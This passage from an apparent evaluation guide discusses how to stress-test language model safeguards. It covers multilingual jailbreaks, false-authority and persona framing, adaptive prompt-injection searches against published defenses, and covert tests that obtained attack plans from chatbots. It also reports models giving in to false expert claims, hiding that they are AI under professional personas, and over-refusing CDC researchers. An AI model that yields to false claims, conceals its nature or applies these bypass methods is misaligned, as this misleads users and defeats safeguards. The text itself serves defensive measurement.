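Human-translated test sets can still contain errors. Deng and colleagues had a second group of native speakers check a sample of MultiJail and aimed for a pass rate above 97%, but native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues rated all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found noticeable problems in 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, so errors mattered mainly for individual prompts. Machine translation is good enough for a first search across many languages, provided a native speaker then reads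 the prompts behind any surprising result and a random sample of prompts. The random sample is needed because a bad translation can hide a failure without making the result look surprising.

Marx and Dunaiski argue that translation quality largely determines whether an attack works in a low-resource language. In longer conversations, the success rate in Zulu rose from 49% with machine translation to 62% with native speakers, and in Afrikaans it rose from 69% to 89%. However, the speakers also adapted their messages to the model's answers, which probably explains much of the gain, since the rate in English also rose, from 73% to 88%, with nothing to translate. Results for individual Zulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, so a test with one speaker may measure that person's skill more than the model's safety in the language.

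Even a perfectly translated prompt can be an odd thing to ask in the target language. Native speakers looked at 30 well-translated MultiJail prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a Bengali request for someone's US Social Security number. To estimate the risk to ordinary users, a developer would do better to sample prompts that people wrote in the language.

Automatic meaning checks can leave some categories with too few prompts. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check whether their translated prompts kept the original intent, and it often returned no verdict on prompts about chemical and biological weapons. Only 3 of the 20 requests they had sampled in that category reached the final analysis. A tester should compare the number of prompts in each category before and after such a check, and have a person review any prompts left without a verdict.

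### Translating the answer before judging it

*Minionese* translates answers into English before judging them because its judge is less reliable in other languages. Deng and colleagues did the same, and their judge agreed closely with human raters (a kappa of 0.86). But the raters read the same translations as the judge, so the kappa doesn't measure what was lost in translation.

Zhang and colleagues' judge read the answers in the original language. Its agreement with human raters averaged 0.75 in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, where the raters were native speakers, and 0.91 in the six languages where raters relied on Google Translate. The difference could be chance, since there were only 30 answers per language, but it is a reason to distrust high agreement on translated text. The safest approach is to judge a sample both in the original language and in translation, and have a native speaker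 settle the disagreements. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) includes a native speaker's spot-check of its judge.

The judge also needs the whole answer. When Zhou and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, 10% of one model's answers were incomplete, and the share differed by up to 6.8 percentage points between language combinations. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens nearly eliminated the problem.

### Weighting the languages

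To estimate how often users will encounter failures, a developer should weight each language by its share of traffic. The developer should also report each language's failure rate separately, because the weighted average can hide a high rate in a language with few users. Counting all languages equally, as Neuwinger and colleagues do, is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate users will encounter, because it gives Luxembourgish as much weight as Spanish.

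An attacker with a translation program can choose any language, regardless of its share of traffic. In Deng and colleagues' test without the jailbreak text, GPT-4's failure rate averaged 6% over nine languages, but 27% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of them. For this threat, a developer should report the share of requests that fail in at least one language, along with the number of languages tried.

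Finding the weakest language takes more data than estimating the average across languages. In Marx and Dunaiski's set of 47 prompts, one answer changes a language's rate by about two percentage points, and the highest of 60 measured rates is probably high partly by luck. A developer can test every language with a modest set of prompts, then retest the few worst languages with new prompts that a native speaker has checked.

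## Persona, authority and hypothetical framing

Typos, paraphrases and translations are supposed to leave the request unchanged, but framing adds context that may change what a good answer looks like. For example, a user may say they are a nurse, explain that the text is for a novel, or beg for help. Testers who count every resulting change in behavior as a failure will penalize a model for using relevant information, but if they excuse every change, they will miss one of the easiest ways to get around a refusal.

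Framing can change who the user claims to be, why they are asking, the role the model plays ("you are an experienced pharmacist"), the tone, or whether the request is presented as real or hypothetical ("suppose a character in my story wanted to..."). Real prompts often combine these, so testers have to vary them one at a time to learn which one matters. Hypothetical versions need the most checking because they can easily turn into a different request, as some did in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

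### Telling context from inconsistency

The developer can decide whether a change in behavior is a failure by asking what the right answer would be if the claim were true, and what would happen if it were false.

If the right answer doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, any change of substance is an inconsistency. If it does, the developer should imagine someone making the claim falsely. The model can take the claim at face value if giving that person the fuller answer would do little harm. If it would do serious harm, the claim alone shouldn't be enough to get the fuller answer, because anyone can type it, and a model that gives that answer anyway has an exploitable inconsistency.

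The line between little and serious harm depends partly on how many people are lying. Let q be the share of people making the claim who are honest, b the benefit of the fuller answer to an honest user, and h the harm when a dishonest one gets it. The fuller answer does more good than harm if

q × b > (1 − q) × h

If 10 out of 11 people who claim a role are honest, answering is justified as long as the harm from one liar is no more than ten times the benefit to one honest user. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but a rough guess is often enough. For instructions that could kill thousands of people, the harm is so large that no realistic share of honest users would justify an answer.

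Three mild examples show how the test works.

A tester can ask a model whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, both with and without the words "I'm a nurse." A nurse may want the mechanism and the signs of bleeding to watch for, while a patient may need a plain warning and the advice to ask a pharmacist. Someone who lies about being a nurse learns nothing dangerous, so the answers can differ in detail and vocabulary. But the combination raises the risk of bleeding whoever is asking, so the model fails if it calls the combination risky in one answer and safe in the other.

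Another user asks for the fake doctor's note from the earlier example, but says it is for training human-resources staff to spot forgeries. A real trainer could use a list of warning signs, or a specimen from an invented clinic with "SAMPLE" printed across it. A usable note would hardly serve the trainer better, and it would give a liar what the refusal was meant to withhold. The model can help with the specimen, but it fails the test if it provides a usable note because of the user's claim.

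In the third example, a user who claims to be a novelist asks for a scene in which a character picks the lock on a garden shed. If the claim is false, the user learns a little about a hobby that people teach openly in videos, so a refusal would be an over-refusal.

Before running the test, the developer should write down the acceptable response to each framed version, so that the judge scores each reply against the right standard. Replacing the claimed job with an irrelevant one also helps. If "I'm a florist" gets the same fuller medical answer as "I'm a nurse," the model isn't responding to the user's expertise.

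### The same case from a clinician and a patient

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models' mental health advice depends on who appears to be asking. They wrote each of 19 cases in three versions, as a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They made five prompts from each version, each ending with a different question, and sent every prompt three times to each of 41 models, which produced 35,055 replies.

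The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of replies to clinicians and 95% of replies to relatives and patients. That difference is mostly sensible, since a psychiatrist gains little from advice to consult a professional.

Lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder, is a harder case to judge. When the prompt ended with an open question about what the model would recommend, the models suggested the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. When the prompt asked specifically about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%, and no reply advised against the drug. So the models usually suggested it to patients who asked about medication, but rarely brought it up themselves.

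This difference may lead some patients to miss a useful treatment because they never hear about the only approved drug. But the drug is a stimulant and carries significant risks for people with bulimia or anorexia, who may describe similar symptoms. The way the models handled the drug once they had mentioned it looks like legitimate sensitivity to context. They gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions to clinicians but only 4 of 265 to relatives and patients, whom they usually referred to a prescriber.

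The study can't show how much of the gap comes from the asker's identity. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a condition, while the relative's version did so in six and the patient's in seven. The clinician also wrote in the clipped style of a medical chart, and the patient made spelling mistakes. To separate these effects, a tester could write prompts for every combination of role, diagnosis and style, including a patient who names the diagnosis and a clinician who misspells words.

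Flathers and colleagues consider a policy of giving clinicians the information and everyone else a referral, which would require either a product that identifies its users or a model that infers from the text whether a user is a clinician. They call the second approach "adversarially brittle," since anyone can learn to write in the style of a medical chart.

### Claims that shouldn't change the answer

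Some medical questions have one right answer for everybody, which makes inconsistency much easier to identify. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), Ping, Çarık and colleagues paired 500 such questions with false claims and tested whether five open models would give in to a user who insisted on the false claim. The user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. They repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

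When the user challenged a model's correct answer, models gave in to laypeople 5.1% of the time, nurses 5.8%, medical students 8.2% and physicians 9.0%. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in to a physician were 2.62 times those for a layperson.

Physicians are usually right about medicine, so a model has some reason to reconsider when one objects. That doesn't explain why the model gave in more often to students than to nurses. Models gave in to 6.3% of challenges even in the half of the conditions where the researchers put the verified answer in the system prompt (the instructions an application gives the model before the user's message). By the test above, this is an inconsistency, because the claim is false whoever makes it.

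The structure of the conversation can also reverse the effect of a frame. When the false claim came in the user's first message, adding several invented sources raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%. When the user made the claim to challenge an earlier answer, the same kind of evidence lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%. A tester who generalized from one arrangement would have been wrong about the other.

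Users can include false information in a prompt without trying to persuade the model of anything. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, put a false health claim before each of 300 test items and labeled it as unsupported by evidence. Four small models answered the items with and without the claim. Adding the claim lowered their average accuracy by 7.2 points, from 63.4% to 56.2%. Replacing medical terms with everyday words lowered it by only 1.4 points.

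More than half of the 7.2-point loss came from one of the three tasks, classifying tweets as for, against or neutral on COVID-19 vaccines, where the average drop was about 12 points. Some models may have classified the added claim instead of the tweet, which would be confusion about the task more than belief in misinformation. The average drop on the other two tasks, research questions and medical exam questions, was under 5 points.

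Some of the remaining loss may come from the extra text itself. Software matched the claims to the questions by shared words, and some claims had little to do with their questions. In one published example, three models changed a correct "yes" about lung cancer survival to "maybe" after reading a claim about intensive-care triage. A version with an irrelevant but true sentence would have shown how much of the loss came from the claim being false.

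Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals with and without the false claim don't overlap, but in their table the intervals overlap for three of the four models. Overlap is also a poor test here because both conditions use the same questions. GPT-4.1 nano changed its answer on about 19.5% of the items, so the standard error of its 8-point drop is at most about 2.6 points, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B's 2.4-point drop could plausibly be due to chance.

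The small loss from lay wording, 1.4 points, reflects only the change in word choice, so it is also less reassuring than it seems. The researchers swapped individual terms using a fixed vocabulary, whereas real patients also leave out details, describe symptoms vaguely and mention things that don't matter.

### Tone

A user's tone is evidence of their state of mind, and a frightened user may need a gentler reply, but tone shouldn't affect whether the model helps with something harmful. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote 512 harmful requests in 11 tones, including polite, fearful, flattering and threatening, and sent them to 16 models. In the largest increase they report, the attack success rate of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 7.0% to 64.5% on HarmBench, one of their three sets of requests.

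That comparison gives the rewritten requests more chances than the originals, which had one try each. After GPT-4.1 rewrote the HarmBench requests in 11 tones, the success rate averaged 36% across the 16 models, but no single tone succeeded more than 13.8% of the time. The 36% must therefore count a request as a success if any of the tones worked.

The original HarmBench requests succeeded 10.4% of the time on average, and only three of the 11 tones raised that rate: curious (13.8%), fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%). Threatening and scolding versions succeeded less than 3% of the time. The average across all 11 tones was 7.4%, so a tone picked at random made a harmful request slightly less likely to succeed, though an attacker who could try every tone did far better.

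Extra tries may not explain the whole increase. Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the emotional versions in a neutral tone before passing them to the model, and the average success rate fell from 36% to 11%, close to that of the originals. If they counted successes the same way, this suggests that tone had an effect of its own. The comparison is imperfect, though, because 11 neutral versions of one request probably read almost alike and so give fewer real chances of success than 11 different tones. GPT-4.1 may also have made some requests milder while removing the emotion.

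### Why false claims are cheap

An attacker can type a false claim about their job in a few seconds and reuse it for any number of requests. If it fails, they can claim another profession. The main risk is that the developer notices and closes the account.

Because lying is so easy, the share of honest people among those making a claim depends on how the model responds to it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a sensitive question and 10 of them intend to misuse the answer. Of the 990 honest users, 100 mention a relevant job. If the misusers mention one at about the same rate, one of them does, and about 1% of the people making the claim are misusers. Once the misusers learn that the claim gets them an answer, all ten make it. Misusers are then 10 of the 110 people making the claim, or 9%, so a claim that was supposed to show that a user was safe now marks a group about nine times as risky as the average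 user.

Under the inequality above, the benefits could justify a harm up to 100 times the benefit to one honest user before this change, but only ten times after it. A developer that estimates q from past traffic will therefore be too optimistic if the new model is easier to persuade than the old one.

In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested false authority on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. They report that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. When they invented a privileged user with special authorization, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. They estimated the attacker's effort at about 45 minutes. Across their attacks, the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its replies had substance.

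A developer who had tested only direct requests would have recorded a failure rate of zero. Struppek and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 99.6% figure. The attack also required access to the system prompt. Customers who build on a model through its programming interface have that access, but users of a chat app normally don't.

A developer can make it harder for users to lie about their credentials by checking them outside the conversation, for instance by offering a separate product to hospitals that verify their staff. The release test for that product could assume a much higher share of honest users, but should still cover stolen accounts and dishonest employees.

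### What four covert tests can show

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a test in spring 2026 in which investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms' safeguards reacted to the prompts by refusing, removing content or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques and obtained a plan from every platform in under 12 hours.

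GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. According to Seikouri's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full document, "viable" meant that a person could probably carry out the plan using the information provided. GAO could not safely verify every step. GAO says the information wasn't new, but that the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months.

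These tests are strong evidence that people without special access could get past the safeguards of all four products as they stood in the spring. For a worst-case question, one confirmed success shows that the risk isn't zero. The times put a rough upper limit on the effort these investigators needed.

The tests say much less about how often such attempts succeed. If a comparable attempt had only a 47% chance of success, four successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time:

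0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

Even this calculation assumes that the four attempts were independent, but the same organization ran them all and used only two scenarios. Readers can't use the results to rank the companies, because each platform faced one scenario and GAO did not reveal which platform was which. They also can't tell how much a false identity or purpose contributed, because GAO did not publish its techniques. To measure how much the chatbots added, GAO would have needed a comparison group using ordinary web searches. The companies have also changed their products since the tests.

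Seikouri reports that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, but these prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators succeeded only after they began improvising in response to the answers. All four platforms would therefore have passed a release test that used only the prewritten prompts.

The commentary also quotes a letter from OpenAI, which reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO counted the same test as a success for the attacker. These findings are compatible because an attacker can build a plan from many replies that look acceptable individually. The judge therefore needs to read the whole conversation when an attack is spread across it.

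### Ordinary use or attack

The same words can belong in both kinds of test. A test of ordinary use should include "I'm a nurse" as often as users write it, along with the lay descriptions, worried tones, fiction and mistaken beliefs found in real conversations. The developer can estimate how often the model gives a wrong or needlessly cautious answer without knowing which users are telling the truth.

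A model fails this test if it wrongly ignores a true claim. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, when a delay could have mattered. A developer who looked only at attacks would see no harm in such a refusal.

The ordinary-use test should also include the role that an application gives the model, because that role accompanies every prompt. A test under neutral instructions may not predict behavior in that role. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models which readily said they were AI under neutral instructions could be much less likely to say so when playing a professional. Results for one profession did not carry over to another, so a developer that offers several personas should test each one. Explicit permission to disclose could make the models more open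 about being AI without ending the role-play.

In an attack test, testers choose frames that might work, even if users rarely write them. They should try several frames on each harmful request, run the unframed request the same number of times, and report the share of requests on which the model fails under at least one frame. Mixing these prompts into the ordinary-use sample would hide the result, because rare frames barely change the average.

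## Optimized and adaptive attacks

A tester who adds typos to a request or translates it can write every prompt before the model answers any of them. An optimized attack keeps or discards prompts based on the model's answers. The final prompts were selected because this particular model failed on them, so they aren't a sample of what users write.

The result therefore depends on the search as well as the model. If a search tries the prompts x₁ to xₙ, then

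largest of p(x₁), …, p(xₙ) ≤ worst-case risk

Trying more prompts can only add successful attacks, so a longer search can make the same model look worse. It can also change which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, giving each the same number of calls to the model under test. With five calls per request, a tree search succeeded on 60.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and a method that alters prompts at random succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, the tree search succeeded on 91.5% and the random method on 96.0%.

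### How the searches differ

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as a loop that proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the best ones and updates the search. The methods differ in what they change and what information they get from each attempt.

| Method | What it changes | Feedback it uses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | Single tokens, often in a string added to the request | How each change of token would affect the chance of a chosen reply | The model's weights |
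| Probability-guided search | Single tokens or whole prompts | The probability of the reply the attacker wants | Output probabilities |
| Model-guided refinement | The wording and framing of one prompt, rewritten by a second language model | The last reply, often with a score | Ordinary use |
| Tree or evolutionary search | Many prompts at once, dropping the weakest | Replies and scores for all of them | Ordinary use |
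| Human experts | Anything, including the overall plan | Whatever they can see, and their own judgment | Ordinary use, or more if the developer allows it |

Gradient-based search takes a lot of computation. Its best-known form uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to write a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based search unreliable against language models and generally prefer methods that work directly on text. In one of these, they used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model on its own results, so it got better at beating the particular defense it faced.

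Any search will exploit mistakes in the scoring. Against one defense, Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score without showing anything about the defense. Testers should therefore count the final successes with a different judge from the one that guided the search, and people should read some of those successes. Testers should also resend each successful prompt, since some will have worked by luck.

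### Twelve defenses, before and after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other material the model reads while working for someone else). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed sets of attack prompts or general-purpose searches not adapted to the defense. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

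An adaptive search beat defenses that worked in very different ways. Two of them changed the prompt to make clear which text the model should trust. Static attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search 96%. Four defenses used a separate classifier to filter out attacks. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Another defense runs the model twice and compares its actions. The search beat it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

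A model with no defense can get a perfect score on a static test. In one benchmark, the static attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who added a useless filter to that model and ran only the static test would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the filter.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favors the people because many worked on each scenario, while the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. In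 one challenge with a defended GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2 to 0.3% worked, so an average over submissions would have looked reassuring.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. They compared the most successful attack of each kind on each defense. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 points on another. However, they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had picked for being vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain some of the increase.

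Attacks optimized against an older model can make a newer one look more robust than it is. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a set of attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. But a new tree search against Gemini 2.5 found an attack that succeeded 94.6% of the time in a scenario involving calendar invitations.

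Adapting an attack doesn't always improve it, however. Shi and colleagues tried three search methods against eight defenses on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, prompts optimized against the undefended model did better than prompts optimized against the defended one. They suspect that some defenses make the feedback too noisy for the search to follow, without making the model any safer. A tester should therefore run both sets of prompts and count a success from either.

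### Four attack families on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), compares static and adaptive attacks on much newer models. Franco tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, hacking and child safety.

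The static templates disguise each request in one of six fixed ways. In one-shot persuasion, an attacker model rewrites the request once, using a persuasion technique, without receiving a reply. Iterative refinement revises a prompt after each refusal, up to 12 times in each of eight parallel runs. The tree search goes three levels deep and keeps up to four candidates at each level. The attacker is always an open model modified so that it does not refuse.

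| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% (partial) | 4.70% (partial) | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The iterative refinement results can't be compared across models because the runs were incomplete. They covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software bug stopped the test. Franco abandoned the Fable 5.1 run because of its cost. Including the missing subcategories could raise or lower Fable 5's rate of 4.70%, although Franco calls it a lower bound. Only the number of successes is a lower bound.

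An attempt also means something different in each row. A tree search can send the model many prompts, while a persuasion attempt sends one. For the templates, each disguise counts as a separate attempt, so the success rate per request could be higher than the rate per attempt in the table. It would be at most 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, if every success came from a different request.

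These templates are nearly useless against these models, but that isn't true of templates in general. In tests by He, Wen and colleagues, a published set of eight templates succeeded on an average of 91% of requests across five older models, as scored by a single automated judge. Developers have had time to train newer models against well-known disguises, so a new disguise might do better than the six Franco tried.

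When the tree search succeeded, it usually did so early. For both Fable models, slightly more than half of the successes came at the first step. A tree search normally has no earlier replies to learn from at that point, so much of its advantage over one-shot persuasion may come from making several attempts at once. Franco concludes that further steps would help an attacker little. But the trees were only three levels deep, so the study can't show what a much longer search would find.

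### The judge panel and the changed attacker

A fast automated scorer flagged apparent successes while the attacks were running. Franco counted a flagged reply as a success only if at least four of five models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful. This removed many false alarms. The panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged replies from iterative refinement against Opus 4.8, so the scorer alone would have given a success rate more than six times as high.

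The judges differed in strictness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of the flagged replies as harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash classified only 20.0% as harmful, so the voting rule strongly affects the results. With tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8's failure rate is 10.4% if one vote is enough, 5.8% if four are required and 1.4% if all five are required. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 does if three or more are required.

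Franco also read some of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasion attacks that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content. A judge given only the opening lines would probably have rated these replies harmless. The panel never received harmful replies that the scorer had missed, and nobody has checked its verdicts against human ones on a large sample.

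Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker model. He argues that a better attacker can't explain the whole difference from Fable 5, because it should have helped about equally with every attack. Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, but tree search less than twice as often. However, a better attacker may help persuasion more, because persuasion gets only one try, while a tree search can make up for poor writing by trying again. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference comes from the attacker, but Franco has not done this, and he treats only the direction of the difference as reliable.

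The scorer that guided the tree search changed too. The panel confirmed 94% of the flagged tree-search replies from Fable 5.1 but 60% of those from Fable 5. Calculating back from these figures gives initial flag rates of about 9.3% of requests for Fable 5.1 and 8.4% for Fable 5, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. A lenient scorer can also make a model look safer, because the search stops at a false success before finding a real one. Some of the tree-search gap between the two Fable models may therefore come from the scoring.

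### How the attack family changes the ranking

Tree search alone would have made Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 look about equally safe, since a difference of 0.2 points is well within chance. Persuasion alone would have made Fable 5.1 look more than twice as bad as Opus 4.8. In child safety, the choice of attack changes which model does best. Tree search succeeded on 10.2% of those requests with Fable 5 and 5.5% with Fable 5.1, while persuasion succeeded on 0.1% and 4.6%, respectively.

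The models also fail on different subjects. Tree search got Opus 4.8 to give harmful cybersecurity help on 11.4% of requests, compared with about 1% for the two Fable models. Fable 5.1's weakest area was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts succeeded. A developer choosing between them would need to know which harms matter most for its product.

Fable 5 leads partly because it answered less often. It returned text for 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. The differences under persuasion remained large, with success rates of 0.7% against Fable 5, 3.1% against Opus 4.8 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in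 how well they resist persuasion.

The three models answered different sets of prompts, so that conclusion needs some care. If Fable 5 declined the most dangerous prompts, comparing the models on the rest isn't fair. An empty reply also protects the public as well as a written refusal, so the rate over all attempts better measures what an attacker can get. Whether so many empty replies are acceptable depends on how often the model also gives them to harmless requests, which the study didn't test. Some of the empty replies may not come from the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to Opus 4.8. If any of these were active during the tests, the results partly measure the safeguards.

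The reversal is even clearer in smaller models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had received extra safety training. With up to ten steps per request, model-guided refinement succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% to the safety-trained version. Gradient-based search succeeded on 36% of requests to the original and 67% to the safety-trained version. The extra training seems to have made the model more resistant to refinement but more vulnerable to gradient-based search. Google's training of Gemini 2.5 also had uneven effects. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of a search that adds random tokens fell from 98.6% to 0%, while that of the tree search fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

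### What a failed search shows

If a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a stated distribution and sees no failures, the average failure rate over that distribution is probably below about 0.3%. An adaptive search that finds no failures in 1,000 attempts gives no such limit, because its prompts aren't a random sample and its results don't establish how the model would respond to other prompts. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can only fail to prove that a defense is broken.

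The researchers' own search failed in about nine of the 29 scenarios it shared with the competition. A developer who relied on that search alone would have recorded that the model resisted attack in those scenarios, but people broke it in all of them. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office saw something similar on a smaller scale when prewritten prompts failed on all four chatbots and improvised ones worked.

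A failed search is still useful because it shows that a given amount of effort did not produce a jailbreak, but "We found no jailbreak" is too vague to use. Testers should report, for example, that a tree search with a named attacker model, ordinary access and 800 queries per request produced no harmful replies to 200 requests, as judged by a named panel. They should also report how many separate runs they made and whether the attacker knew how the defense worked.

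A failed search for attacks is more convincing if testers first run the same search on a model with a known weakness. If it can't find that weakness, its failure on the new model means little. Testers should also check how the success rate changed with the number of queries. If it was still rising when the budget ran out, more queries would probably have produced more successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues also recommend giving human attackers full details of the defenses, so they don't have to discover by trial and error what a real attacker might learn from a leak or a published paper.

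### Attackers with limited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works at all. An objection from He, Wen and colleagues is that unlimited access is unrealistic, because commercial services limit query rates, watch for abuse and suspend accounts. Ehghaghi and colleagues make a similar argument from economics. They say attackers weigh an attack's cost against its gain, so a developer can deter them by making attacks expensive, and a test should measure that expense.

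This objection is right about what a release rule can require. If a model had to resist every possible attack at any budget, no current model would be likely to pass, and the rule couldn't be used to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

That problem arose in practice in June 2026. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its own staff, outside companies and two governments tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to cut off access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. Anthropic believed the order was a response to a much narrower bypass, which someone had used to find a few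 minor, already known software flaws. On the day of the order, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past the model's filters within two days.

A narrow bypass doesn't contradict the earlier tests, which found no universal jailbreak but couldn't rule out narrower ones. Experts also disagreed about whether the government's example counted as a jailbreak. Techzine reports that Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read the underlying report, thinks the example did not count. It also reports that more than a hundred security experts wanted the order withdrawn. Anthropic suspects that no model can currently achieve perfect resistance. Myle's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* reports experts' warnings that demanding zero jailbreaks would stop every frontier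 model release.

The objection applies much less to the failures in the studies above, because most of those attacks needed few resources. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defense. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. Query limits also matter less if the attacker searches on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized attacks on one open model and then used them on another, Qwen3 8B, where 15% succeeded. That rate is low, but the target model's owner could not have noticed the search.

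A sensible test therefore gives attackers a budget similar to that of the people the release decision is about, and lets them adapt their attacks within it. Fixes need the same kind of test. Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases," according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique. To find out whether the classifier also stops modified versions, testers have to give people who know how it works time to revise the attack.

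## How repeated attempts and uneven risk make averages misleading

An attacker who doesn't know how to improve a prompt can send it again. How much this helps depends on how evenly the model's risk of failure is spread across requests, which an average failure rate doesn't show.

Consider again Model A, which has a 1% risk on every request, and Model B, which always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest. Both fail on 1% of single attempts, but suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at each request. For Model A, the chance that a given request succeeds at least once is

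1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

so practically every request eventually gets an unsafe answer. For Model B, the share of requests that succeed is still 1%.

ASR@N is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

ASR@N = the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N over all requests

Models A and B are the two extremes. For a given average risk, ASR@N is highest when every request has the same risk, and lowest when each request either always succeeds or never does. If a developer knows only that 1% of single attempts succeed, ASR@1000 could be anywhere from 1% to almost 100%.

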